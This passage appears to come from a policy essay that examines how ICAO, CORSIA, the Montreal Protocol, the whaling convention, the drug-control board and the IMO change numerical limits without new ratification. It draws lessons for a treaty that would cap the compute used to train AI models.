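The records of these differences are untidy. An ICAO working paper concluded that the organisation's documents needed to be clearer and more consistent about what a difference is, and another paper for the Assembly raised states' trouble in meeting the dates set for some standards. Untidy records are tolerable for runway lights, but if states could decline a compute limit, inspectors would need to know on any given day which limit each state had accepted.

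A state can file a difference from a new rule of the air for its own airspace, but not for the high seas. Article 12 of the Convention makes the rules in force there "those established under this Convention", and each state must ensure that its aircraft obey them. So 24 members of the Council can change what every state's civil aircraft must do over more than half of the planet's surface. A state that objects can try to persuade a majority to disapprove the rule, or it can leave the Convention on a year's notice. Governments gave up very little by agreeing to this, because no state's law governed that airspace and two sets of rules in it would cause collisions. A data centre, however, nearly always stands on some state's territory. Article 1 would suggest the opposite approach there, because it recognises each state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the air above its land.

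The Convention also excludes military, customs and police aircraft, and Article 89 preserves a state's freedom of action in war, or in a national emergency that it has declared and reported to the Council. A compute treaty that copied these exclusions would leave military training runs unlimited, and a government could escape the treaty's other limits by declaring an AI emergency.

### What it costs to decline

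A state may lawfully choose weaker rules than ICAO's, but the Convention lets other states refuse entry to its aircraft and crew, which can hurt its airlines commercially. Under Article 33, states must recognise one another's certificates for aircraft and crew only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. Where an aircraft or pilot falls short, Article 39 requires the certificate to list the shortcomings, and Article 40 bars that aircraft or pilot from international flights unless each state entered gives permission.

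For this to work, other governments need to know which states fall short. ICAO began compulsory safety audits in 1999 with its Assembly's approval, though each state signs a memorandum with ICAO before auditors come. Auditors ask the national regulator several hundred questions about its laws, its staff, how it licenses pilots and how it handles safety problems. The score, called effective implementation, is the percentage of applicable questions that the state answers satisfactorily. ICAO had asked states to reach 75% by 2022. The world average in the early 2020s was about 69%, and individual states ranged from below 20% to above 95%. India's score rose from about 70% in 2018 to 85% in 2022. These scores measure whether a regulator can do its job, so they are only indirect evidence of how safely its airlines fly, but they do show that "mostly comply" overstates how well many countries comply.

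ICAO publishes the most serious findings but cannot stop a flight. National governments do that, the United States most systematically. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated foreign regulators against ICAO standards. If it puts a country in Category 2, that country's airlines may keep their existing US services under closer checks, but they cannot add routes or carry a US airline's code on their flights. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014 and restored its rating in April 2015. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023, and its airlines could not add US routes while their American competitors could.

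In Thailand's case, ICAO and national regulators acted on the same weaknesses. An ICAO audit in early 2015 found serious faults in how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai carriers, ICAO posted a public warning in June, and the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating in December. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the rating until April 2025. ICAO set the standard and provided much of the evidence, but governments with valuable markets imposed the penalties and decided for themselves when to lift them.

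Other states can refuse to recognize even a powerful state's safety certification. The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but after a second one crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did, and Chinese airlines did not resume commercial flights with it until January 2023. This gives some hope that the United States and China could hold each other to a technical standard. But China was a market Boeing wanted to sell to, and its airlines could fly other aircraft in the meantime. A government that refuses to admit a rival's AI models loses their benefits, while the rival can still use them.

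The Convention's own penalties for states are weak by comparison. The Council reports infractions and can rule on disputes between members, and the Assembly can suspend the votes of a state that defaults on such a ruling. In May 2025 the Council found Russia responsible under the Convention for the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Russia rejected the finding and appealed to the International Court of Justice. That autumn the Assembly condemned Russia and North Korea for breaches that included interference with satellite navigation signals. The interference had continued even though the Council had repeatedly expressed concern, according to Asian Aviation's *ICAO Assembly News in Brief*.

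### CORSIA, a charge on growth

The rules discussed so far make flying safer or easier. In October 2016 ICAO's Assembly agreed to a scheme less welcome to airlines, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). Airlines must pay for carbon dioxide emissions from international flights above a baseline by buying and cancelling credits from projects elsewhere that cut or remove emissions. They can reduce the bill by burning approved cleaner fuels. The scheme doesn't limit how fast an airline can grow, as long as it pays. Climate Focus (2026) points out that it offers ways to compensate for emissions instead of requiring the sector to eliminate them.

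The 2016 decision on CORSIA was an Assembly resolution, which sets policy but does not bind members as a treaty would. The Council turned it into standards in June 2018, when it adopted Volume IV of Annex 16, the annex on environmental protection. Those standards cover how airlines monitor emissions, how states report them, and how many credits each airline owes. The Council used the ordinary Article 90 procedure, so Article 38 applies to the standards, and EU governments filed differences at once because their own emissions trading law did not match them. ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2026) reported in March that the Council had adopted another amendment and that the third edition of the volume should apply from 1 January 2027.

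The current terms are in ICAO's *Resolution A42-22*, which the Assembly passed in 2025. Until 2032, what an airline owes depends only on its own emissions and the growth of the whole sector:

offset = E × (T − 0.85 × T₂₀₁₉) / T

E is the airline's emissions on covered routes in a given year, T is the total for all airlines on those routes, and T₂₀₁₉ is the same total in 2019. GreenAir News reported that ICAO set the 2024 baseline, 85% of T₂₀₁₉, at 305.5 million tonnes. If the 2024 total were 360 million tonnes, the fraction would be 15.1%, and an airline that emitted 10 million tonnes would have to offset about 1.5 million of them. If the baseline were all of 2019's emissions, the same airline would have to offset only about 16,000 tonnes.

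ICAO has changed the baseline twice. The 2016 design used the average of 2019 and 2020 emissions. Emissions fell so far during the pandemic that this average would have been roughly 70% of the 2019 level, and airlines would have owed large offsets just for returning to earlier traffic levels. In June 2020 the Council, citing the resolution's safeguard against an inappropriate economic burden, substituted 2019 alone for the pilot phase of 2021 to 2023. EDF's *CORSIA at a crossroads* (2026) notes that airlines ended up owing nothing for that phase. In 2022 the Assembly set the baseline for 2024 to 2035 at 85% of 2019 emissions. Climate Focus and EDF both describe this as a tightening, which it was relative to the full 2019 level, but the baseline is still higher than the original formula would have produced.

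ICAO's correction of the baseline is probably the best evidence from aviation for letting an agency change a numerical limit itself. If a treaty had fixed the 2016 formula, governments would have been left with a baseline that made no sense, and they would have had to ratify a correction during a pandemic or quietly ignore the rule. ICAO corrected it within months. But ICAO first used this power to loosen the limit, under pressure from an industry in trouble. The next change came with a concession to fast-growing airlines, which got much less attention.

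Under the 2016 design, an airline's own growth would have determined at least 20% of its offsetting requirement from 2030 and at least 70% from 2033. The 2022 Assembly cut these shares to zero and 15%. If an airline's covered emissions rose from 4 million tonnes in 2019 to 10 million, with the sector's fraction still at 15.1%, its own growth factor would be (10 − 0.85 × 4)/10, or 66%. It would have to offset about 5.1 million tonnes with a 70% weight on its own growth, but only 2.3 million with a 15% weight. Other airlines therefore offset part of its growth. In contrast, a limit on the size of the largest AI training run would stop the leading developer first and give its competitors time to catch up.

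### The holdouts and the phase that begins in 2027

Participation was voluntary until the end of 2026. Eighty-eight states took part in 2021 and 130 in 2026. The rules apply by route, so every airline flying between two countries must offset unless either country stays out. When China stayed out, Air France and Air China were both exempt on their flights to Beijing. This removes much of the competitive advantage a country's airlines might gain if it stays out, although passengers can still change planes at an exempt hub.

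China intended to join the pilot phase but withdrew. According to a source in a report carried by EnviroNews Nigeria, it wanted credits from Chinese projects to count. At the 2019 Assembly, China and Russia, with India's backing, demanded a secret ballot on the scheme, which they believed penalised developing countries. The motion passed by 92 votes to 25 with 10 abstentions, as AFP reported in The Daily Star's *Civil aviation aims for long-term CO2 cuts*. All three states also filed reservations. ICAO's *Summary Listing of Reservations to Resolutions A40-18 and A40-19* shows that China objected to eleven operative paragraphs of the companion resolution on climate change, Russia to twelve and India to four. In 2022, according to ICAO's submission to a UN climate meeting, China, Eritrea, Russia and Venezuela filed reservations to the new resolutions, but India did not. A reservation of this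 kind records a government's disagreement, but a state still needs to file a difference to opt out of the standards in Annex 16.

From 1 January 2027, CORSIA, ICAO's aviation emissions scheme, becomes what ICAO calls mandatory for any state that had more than 0.5% of international air traffic in 2018, or was among the largest states that together made up 90% of it. The least developed countries, small island states and landlocked developing countries are exempt unless they volunteer. ICAO counts 134 participants from that date. "Mandatory" here means that the duty applies by default, and nothing in Article 38 excludes emissions standards from the right to file a difference. ICAO's resolution on the scheme leaves enforcement to national governments, which have to write the duty into their own law before they can fine any airline. The FAA's CORSIA reporting programme for US airlines was voluntary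 when it was set up in 2019.

The big holdouts have moved toward joining CORSIA. India decided to take part from 2027, according to Aviation News Online's *India to participate in CORSIA from 2027*. At the end of the 2025 Assembly, China's delegate said his government was "willing to reduce the scope of our reservations", partly because the new resolutions offered more support for implementation. ATAG, which had followed the talks for fifteen years, called this a significant shift. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese finance site 中财网 reported in *中国民航2027年入CORSIA 推动SAF与碳信用双爆发* that China's aviation regulator would participate from 2027 to 2029 in an "autonomous and orderly" way, on all routes between China and other participants. Chinese airlines will have to use offsets that their own government recognises. This is only a preference for domestic suppliers if Beijing chooses from the credits that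 ICAO has approved, but if it recognises others, China will be running its own version of the scheme under ICAO's name. Russia is above the traffic threshold, and an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) names it among the reluctant states that agreed to participate, but Russia's reservations make it uncertain what it will do.

China is joining a scheme that will not stop its airlines from growing. According to Yicai's summary in *《民航绿色发展“十五五”实施方案》印发* (2026), China's aviation plan to 2030 aims to cut carbon dioxide per tonne-kilometre flown by 4% from the previous five-year period. Total emissions will rise if traffic grows by more than about 4%. The plan also calls for a system to control total emissions, but its numerical target for flying is based on efficiency.

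The main test of compliance is still to come, because airlines have until January 2028, more than eleven years after the Assembly agreed to the scheme, to cancel credits for the 2024–2026 phase. *CORSIA* (Thome, 2026) republishes estimates by the airline trade body IATA that airlines will owe offsets for between 169.5 and 214.8 million tonnes from that phase. Credits are scarce, partly because a project's host country must issue a letter authorising their use, and research cited by 中财网 puts the shortage at 150 million. IATA nonetheless said in October that CORSIA would have mitigated about 200 million tonnes by the end of 2026, as Orient Aviation's *IATA marks the 10th anniversary of CORSIA* (2026) reported. That figure is close to the total airlines owe, most of which they have not yet cancelled credits for. Emissions reporting also has gaps. GreenAir News noted that 126 states reported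 their airlines' emissions for 2024, and that the total relied on estimates for 12 more.

Governments that want a tougher limit are also impatient. The EU is considering extending its emissions trading scheme to flights to destinations within 5,000 km. IATA opposes the extension, which is hard to reconcile with the Assembly's insistence that CORSIA be the only global scheme of its kind. The Taipei Times article says the compromises that brought in the reluctant states left CORSIA with a negligible environmental benefit. That judgment is harsh when the scheme's first bills are not yet due, but the deal was certainly cheap for airlines. In 2018 ATAG, citing ICAO figures, expected CORSIA to cost them between $1.5 billion and $6.2 billion in 2025, when the industry's revenue was nearly $1 trillion.

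ICAO has therefore shown that a rule-setter can get most large states to accept a limit on growth in an industry they are trying to expand. It let airlines buy carbon credits for emissions above the limit, gave reluctant states ten years, and kept the price low. A compute growth allowance has no obvious equivalent of a carbon credit, since paying for safety research elsewhere does not shrink a training run. CORSIA's timing is also poorly suited to AI, since the Council reviews the scheme only every three years and the Assembly must then decide on any change.

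### Would states keep to a cap?

A sceptic could accept that ICAO's standards work but deny that a compute limit would. On this view, aviation standards need almost no enforcement because airlines, airports and regulators all gain from using the same procedures, whereas a compute limit gives each state a reason to cheat. Suppose two states must choose between two radio procedures. Each gains 3 if they pick the same one and 0 if they don't, so once they agree, neither has a reason to switch. Now suppose they agree on a compute limit. Each gains 3 if both keep to it and 1 if both break it, but if only one breaks it, that state gains 4 and the other gains 0. Whatever the other does, each state gains 1 more by breaking the limit, so both break it and each ends up with 1.

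The objection fits radio procedures better than it fits aviation safety. Inspecting airlines properly costs money, and a poor state can save that money while its airlines keep flying. This is why audit scores average 69% and why the FAA's ratings are needed. ICAO has had to deal with cheating all along. Where it has succeeded, a state that fell short risked losing access to other countries' airspace and passengers. A compute agreement would need a comparable benefit that could be withheld. Sastry and colleagues suggest reducing the flow of chips to violators, which could serve this purpose, though it would do little against a state that makes its own chips or controls the supply.

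CORSIA is closer to the sceptic's case, and its early record supports the sceptic because the states with the most growth to protect stayed out while participation was voluntary. Their entry in 2027 counts against the strongest version of the objection but doesn't refute it, because CORSIA changed the incentives as well as the rules. The route rule removed most of the gain from staying out, and cheap credits made joining less expensive.

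The payoffs for AI might also be different. A government that thought a rush to larger models could end in a disaster at home might gain only 2 from breaking the cap alone. It would then prefer to keep the cap if its rival did, for a payoff of 3, but would still break it if it expected the rival to, because it would get 1 instead of 0. Each side would mainly need assurance about what the other was doing. Reliable inspection can provide that, but a council's power to change the limit cannot. The sceptic's argument is therefore much weaker if governments come to fear AI than if they see it mainly as a prize.

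Partial compliance would also be a greater problem for a limit on training compute than it is for CORSIA. CORSIA addresses total emissions, so covering about 85% of international aviation, as IATA expects it to from 2027, deals with most of the problem even if the rest stays out. A compute limit is meant to restrain the largest training run anywhere, so it would fail if just the leading developer's home state filed a difference.

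## Bodies that change a number inside an existing treaty

ICAO can change a rule without waiting for every member to ratify it. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, the whaling convention, the drug-control treaties and the main convention on pollution from ships similarly allow a number in their text to be changed without reopening the rest. These treaties' rules for a government that opposes the new number differ greatly.

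### The Montreal Protocol's adjustment clause

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987 and now with 198 parties, sets percentages and dates for cutting the production and consumption of each group of chemicals it controls. Article 2(9), the adjustment clause, lets the parties change those numbers by vote, and the new numbers bind every party without new ratification. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* gives the current procedure. A proposal must go to the parties at least six months before the meeting that decides on it, and the parties must first try for consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt the change, which normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary notifies the parties. A government that opposed the change cannot file an objection and can avoid the new numbers only by leaving the Protocol, which requires a year's notice.

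The two thirds must also include a majority of the developing-country parties and a majority of the others. If 110 developing countries and 40 others voted, the 110 could reach two thirds (100 votes) on their own, but they would still need 21 of the 40. The 1987 text instead required the two thirds to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, so the heaviest users could block a change together. *The London Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 1990) replaced that test with the double majority. If an AI treaty applied the 1987 test to training compute, any state with more than half of the compute would have a veto. Neither the United States nor China would have a veto under a double majority.

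The parties used the clause most forcefully on CFCs, the refrigerants and aerosol gases that did much of the damage to the ozone layer. The original schedule required developed countries to cut their use to half of 1986 levels by 1999. An adjustment in 1990 replaced this with a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996. Governments that had ratified a 50 percent cut therefore had to stop using CFCs altogether, without ratifying anything further. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, credits the clause with making such changes possible sooner.

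Other adjustments changed very little text. In 1995 the Meeting of the Parties' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* replaced "Three point one" with "Two point eight" in the formula that caps developed countries' use of HCFCs, the chemicals then used in place of CFCs. A cut in the growth factor g of a compute allowance would change a treaty's text in much the same way.

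The adjustment clause covers only chemicals that the Protocol already controls. To add a chemical, the parties must adopt an amendment, which binds only those that ratify it. At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments entered into force in March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), but the amendment needed ratifications and did not enter into force until August 1992. By September 1999, DeSombre notes, 136 of the 170 parties had ratified it.

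The newest amendment took longer still. It limits HFCs, another family of refrigerants, which barely harm ozone but warm the climate. Governments negotiated for seven years before they agreed to it at Kigali in 2016. The limits took effect in 2019 for the states that had ratified, but the US Senate consented only in September 2022. In October 2026 the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) counted 175 ratifications and reported that almost all parties had met their first targets. If an AI treaty divided its subject in the same way, the parties could lower g by vote but would have to ratify a limit on anything the treaty had not named.

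### What the panels do, and why states stayed

Article 2(9) requires the parties to base adjustments on assessments by expert panels, which report at least every four years but cannot change a number themselves. One panel covers atmospheric science, another the effects of ozone loss on people and nature, and a third the technology and cost of alternatives. Many members of the technology panel come from the industries concerned, so delegates can learn whether a substitute works before they vote to ban what it replaces. In *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), the International Ozone Commission expected the next scientific assessment by the end of the year.

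Scientists can also check governments' reports against atmospheric measurements. At the parties' meeting in November 2026, the panels showed that the atmosphere contains more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reported emissions account for. The parties responded mildly, encouraging states to share data and asking for more analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat. No instrument could measure the world's training compute in this way, so an AI panel would depend far more on what inspectors and developers told it.

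The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings, most recently in 2018. Every adjustment passed by consensus, so how a large state would react to losing a vote is untested. The threat of a vote may still have softened opposition, and no party has ever left the treaty.

Leaving the Protocol would be expensive because parties must ban trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside it. Under the London Amendment, a state counts as an outsider for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply and a Multilateral Fund that covers their agreed additional costs. In November the parties set the fund's budget for 2027 to 2029 at $695 million, nearly half of it carried over from earlier years. When Russia missed the 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs, other governments helped pay to close its CFC factories, and production ended in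 2000.

CFC producers had their own reasons to accept the limits. According to DeSombre, American producers, including DuPont, expected strict rules at home and preferred that foreign competitors face them too. Some of these firms also stood to sell the substitutes, which did less damage to the ozone layer. AI developers can also substitute better algorithms for compute, but these produce the same capability that a compute limit is supposed to hold back.

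The Protocol also complicates the choice between an agency that inspects and one that sets rules. Its secretariat cannot set any limit, because the parties vote on the numbers themselves. An AI treaty could copy this by giving an agency only the power to inspect and leaving g to a meeting of the parties. States would still give up the right to refuse a change, but they would give it up to one another rather than to international officials.

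### The whaling moratorium and the right to object

The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (International Whaling Commission, 1946) keeps its catch limits in an attached Schedule. The Commission, in which each member government has one vote, can amend the Schedule by three quarters of the votes cast. An amendment takes effect after ninety days, but a government that objects within that period is not bound until it withdraws its objection. One objection also gives every other member at least ninety more days to object. This extension is evidently meant for whaling countries that might accept a limit only if their competitors did too. If compute limits followed the same rule, an American objection would give China time to file its own.

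In July 1982 the Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The change needed 24 votes. Many of the countries that voted in favour had joined in the previous few years and did not hunt whales. The Convention requires amendments to rest on scientific findings, but the Commission's Scientific Committee had not recommended a blanket ban.

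Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule*. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. Japan withdrew its objection, and with it a permanent legal right, in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened to cut Japanese boats' access to American fishing grounds. The United States soon ended foreign fishing there anyway.

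Norway kept its objection. It paused commercial whaling after the 1987 season, resumed in 1993, and has hunted minke whales ever since while remaining a member in good legal standing. The International Whaling Commission (1998) listed the Norwegian catch in its annual report as whaling under objection.

Japan could not revive its objection. It relied instead on Article VIII, which lets a government issue its own permits to kill whales for research, and Japan allowed the meat to be sold. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research under that article. In 2018 Japan proposed restoring commercial catch limits and easing the voting rules, and lost by 41 votes to 27. It gave notice of withdrawal that December, left on 30 June 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, but it stopped hunting in the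 Antarctic.

Iceland did not object to the moratorium in 1982, but it found a way to object later by leaving the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and rejoining in 2002 with a reservation. The Commission's *2002 Special Meeting* (2002) reproduces the reservation's terms. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006 and continued even though other members disputed whether a state could rejoin on those terms. Public opinion and domestic politics may now end the whaling that the treaty did not stop. *Iceland towards ban on whaling* (Williams, 2026) reports that the government plans to introduce a bill for a permanent ban in February 2027. The government had still authorised a catch of 150 fin whales and 168 minke whales for the 2026 season.

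Despite these escapes, the moratorium cut whaling drastically. A report by the campaign group AWI (2018) counted 38,539 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland since 1986. In the early 1960s, whalers worldwide killed more than that in a single year. As with CORSIA, partial compliance still helped, because sparing each whale has value regardless of what Norway does.

The three-quarters rule has also made the zero catch limit very hard to change. The 1982 decision told the Commission to consider other limits by 1990, but opponents of whaling have always had more than the quarter of votes they need to block a change. In October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and its co-sponsors withdrew a resolution meant to help commercial hunting resume, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026). When any change needs a large majority, the number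 already in the treaty tends to stay. It would therefore matter a lot whether a compute allowance kept rising or froze when the parties failed to agree.

### Drug estimates that governments file for themselves

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) is the closest example of officials setting a quantity for an individual country. The UN's Economic and Social Council elects the Board's thirteen members, who serve as independent experts. Under the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, each government sends the Board a yearly estimate of how much morphine, codeine and other controlled drugs it needs for medicine and science. The Board examines and publishes these estimates. According to INCB's *Narcotic Drugs* (2024), estimates that the Board has confirmed have "legal value" and allow parties to calculate the most that a country may acquire.

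Article 21 limits what a country may manufacture and import in a year to the sum of what it consumes, exports, turns into other drugs and adds to its stocks, within its estimates. If the country exceeds this limit and a surplus remains at the end of the year, the Board deducts the surplus from the next year's total. For example, a country that needs 100 kg of morphine but begins the year with a 10 kg surplus may acquire only 90 kg. A government whose estimate was too low can file a supplementary one at any time, with an explanation. In the 1980s the Board sent out such changes every month (INCB 1986).

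If a government files no estimate, the Board sets one, with the government's cooperation where possible. Its predecessor, the Supervisory Body, already had this power under a 1931 treaty. According to an article from UNODC (1961), the UN's drugs office, 106 of 113 countries and 65 of 67 dependent territories had filed estimates when the Supervisory Body prepared the figures for 1961. It set estimates for the other nine, so every country and territory on the list had a ceiling. Since a protocol amending the Single Convention entered into force in 1975, the Board has also been able to publish its own estimate when it disagrees with a government's.

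This is a narrow rule-setting power, because the Board's number changes what a state may do and the state does not have to consent again. It works mainly through exporters, since a party may not knowingly allow drug exports that would take the receiving country over its total, even if that country never joined the treaty. A government therefore gains nothing by refusing to file. Countries that export advanced chips could agree to a similar rule, under which a state that declared no data centres would get a default allocation instead of an unlimited one.

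The Board's latest annual report calls the diversion of lawfully made narcotics into illicit markets "very low", according to Global Issues' *UN drug alert stops shipment* (2026). The Board is judging its own system, and its assessment does not cover drugs made illegally from the start. The system has also failed to prevent shortages of medical narcotics. Many poor countries file estimates far below what their patients need, and people there die in pain that morphine would relieve.

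Letting governments estimate their own compute needs in this way would be risky. The Board can compare a morphine estimate with medical need, and a health ministry has little reason to ask for ten times too much. A government with an AI industry would have a strong reason to ask for too much compute, and an agency would have no equivalent of hospital records to check the estimate against.

States have contested the drug treaties' prohibitions more than their estimates. IDPC (2013), a network of groups that favour drug-law reform, recounts that Bolivia withdrew from the Single Convention on 1 January 2012. Bolivia wanted to protect coca-leaf chewing, which the treaty required it to abolish. In 2013 it rejoined with a reservation, as Iceland had. A third of the parties could have blocked its return, but only fifteen objected. Uruguay and Canada legalised recreational cannabis without leaving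 the treaty. Under Article 14 the Board can recommend that other parties stop trading drugs with a country that seriously endangers the treaty's aims, but it has not imposed such an embargo over cannabis.

### Tacit acceptance at the International Maritime Organization

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, used to wait for enough governments to explicitly accept an amendment before it took effect. It adopted six sets of amendments to its 1960 safety convention between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force, according to IMO's *Conventions*. It therefore turned to tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object first.

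Under MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, two thirds of the parties present and voting must adopt an amendment. The parties then have at least ten months to object. The amendment fails if a third of them object, or if the objecting parties' merchant fleets make up half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months later, so the process takes at least sixteen months. A party can still declare that it does not accept an amendment, but its shipowners gain little because other parties apply the same rules to every ship that enters their ports.

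This procedure attracted little attention outside the industry for decades, until the IMO tried to use it for a charge on greenhouse gas emissions. The Net-Zero Framework would have limited the emissions from each unit of energy in a ship's fuel, with the limits tightening every year from 2028 to 2035. As under ICAO's CORSIA, companies could have paid for exceeding the limits. They would have had to buy "remedial units", and the proceeds would have gone into a fund that helps developing countries. In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The IMO planned to adopt it that October and bring it into force in March 2027.

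The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition. In October, US officials threatened governments that supported the framework with visa restrictions, port fees and other penalties. At the meeting, the United States asked for explicit acceptance, which would require two thirds of the parties to accept the framework in writing after its adoption. Supporters protested that the IMO had relied on tacit acceptance for half a century. Brazil's delegate said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work" (Lloyd's List, *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*). China backed the framework early in the week but seemed to favour explicit acceptance a day later.

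The committee never settled the point. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49. It needed only a simple majority, whereas adopting the framework required two thirds. The framework's opponents also had good reason to fight it before adoption, because afterwards a state's silence would have counted in the framework's favour.

*IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the framework came through another round of talks in September 2026 largely intact. By late November a working group had failed to agree on a text, and several delegations were arguing that compulsory payments fell outside the relevant annex of MARPOL. On the first day of the committee's next meeting, the IMO scheduled the framework for that Friday, which was set aside for a possible vote on adoption (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero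 Framework Vote This Week*, 2026), but the committee did not vote.

The meeting ended on 4 December 2026 with an outline for a weaker package. It replaces the framework's two sets of targets with a single set that would later split in two, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The numbers are still open. Companies could invest in cleaner shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. The rules would enter into force in 2029, with compliance from January 2030, and governments will negotiate the new text in April. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's Secretary-General, defended the decision not to force a vote, saying that winning at the expense of unity could complicate putting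 the rules into practice.

He may be right about that, but the delay does harm, and the opponents have already got much of what they wanted. Tacit acceptance speeds up a change only after governments have adopted it. It worked well for technical amendments that most shipowners could accept, but it did not help the framework's supporters get it adopted.

### Who stayed and who left

| Treaty | Who proposes a number | Who decides | Way out for a dissenting state | Time to take effect |
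|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (adjustments) | Parties, using the panels' assessments | Parties, by consensus or by two thirds with a majority in both groups | None except leaving | About 8 months after adoption |
| Whaling convention | Member governments | Three quarters of members voting | Objection within the time limit | 3 months, or at least 6 if anyone objects |
| Single Convention on drugs | Each government for itself, or the Board if it files nothing | The Board's thirteen experts | Supplementary estimate | The next calendar year, with revisions during the year |
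| MARPOL (tacit acceptance) | Member governments | Two thirds of parties voting, unless enough object afterwards | Declaration of non-acceptance | At least 16 months after adoption |

Even the quicker procedures are slow compared with AI development. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will nearly triple in eight months and grow more than eightfold in sixteen. Negotiators could shorten the waiting periods, but these mostly give governments time to change their own laws. With a shorter period, a state that needs new legislation to bind its developers would be in breach until that legislation passed.

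Iceland, Japan and Bolivia each left a treaty that banned something they meant to go on doing, after missing or giving up their chance to object. None of them lost much trade by leaving. Norway wanted the same thing as Japan but didn't need to leave, because it had kept its objection. A right to object therefore seems to keep governments inside a treaty, but only because it leaves them free to carry on as before.

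The Montreal Protocol also reduced permitted quantities to zero and gave dissenters no right to object, yet nobody left. The obvious difference is that outsiders lost access to the chemicals, while poorer members got time and money. The drug treaties also work through trade, by using exporters to hold countries to their estimates. How much each feature contributed is hard to say, since the ozone regime had most of the advantages at once. DeSombre warned that the ozone problem was unusually tractable because it involved a limited set of man-made chemicals and an industry whose interests governments could align with a phase-out.

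For AI, the closest equivalent to the Protocol's trade ban would be control over advanced chips, which would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of them. The shipping talks suggest that the United States might also be able to delay a new limit it opposed. It and its allies persuaded enough governments to put off the vote on the Net-Zero Framework, so Washington did not have to object under MARPOL's rules or leave the convention.

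## Which decisions a compute growth allowance requires

States that want to limit training compute would first have to agree on what to count. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could vote on numbers because they already agreed on what the numbers measured, and a tonne of a given CFC is the same in every country. People in Washington and the AI industry now often speak of "pacing", or choosing how fast AI development proceeds, but nobody knows what that would involve in practice, as Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*.

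A compute growth allowance requires at least seven decisions. A treaty can fix some of them in advance, and an inspectorate can settle others as technical parameters. The rest need a rule-setter, which could be the agency's council or a meeting of the parties.

| Decision | Question to settle | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | Which operations count, and how to measure them | Treaty for the categories, inspectorate for conversion rates and sampling, rule-setter for new training methods |
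| Baseline | The limit in the first year (A₀) | Treaty |
| Yearly factor | How fast the limit rises or falls (g) | Treaty, though the number may soon be wrong |
| Division | How much each state or company may use | Treaty |
| Exemptions | Which computing escapes the limit | Treaty for whole classes, rule-setter for individual waivers |
| Routine revision | When and how g changes | Treaty for a schedule or formula, rule-setter for anything needing judgement |
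| Emergency change | Whether to freeze or cut the limit at once | Treaty for an automatic trigger, otherwise a rule-setter |

### The counting rule

The simplest counting rule adds up every operation used to adjust one model's parameters, from the first stage of training to the last. Even that total depends on the number format. Chips can store numbers in 16 bits or 8, and they perform more operations per second in the coarser 8-bit format. The forum user Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, put the gain at 4.4 times on Nvidia's Rubin chips, compared with the usual factor of two on older ones. If inspectors logged hours of chip use, a developer with Rubin chips could therefore do 4.4 times as much arithmetic in the same logged hours by switching from 16 bits to 8. Inspectors could correct for this with conversion rates, much as the IAEA chose its significant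 quantities. But a new rate would change how much training a developer may do, so negotiators would be wise to write the method of calculating it into the treaty.

Reinforcement learning is a harder case because much of its computation closely resembles the computation used to answer customers. In this later stage of training, a model attempts many problems, and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to favour the attempts that scored well. This can greatly improve a model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A treaty that counted only pretraining would have left developers free to make that whole improvement. The rule has to cover both the attempts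 and the adjustments. Companies can evidently count both, since Anthropic's figure of less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN.

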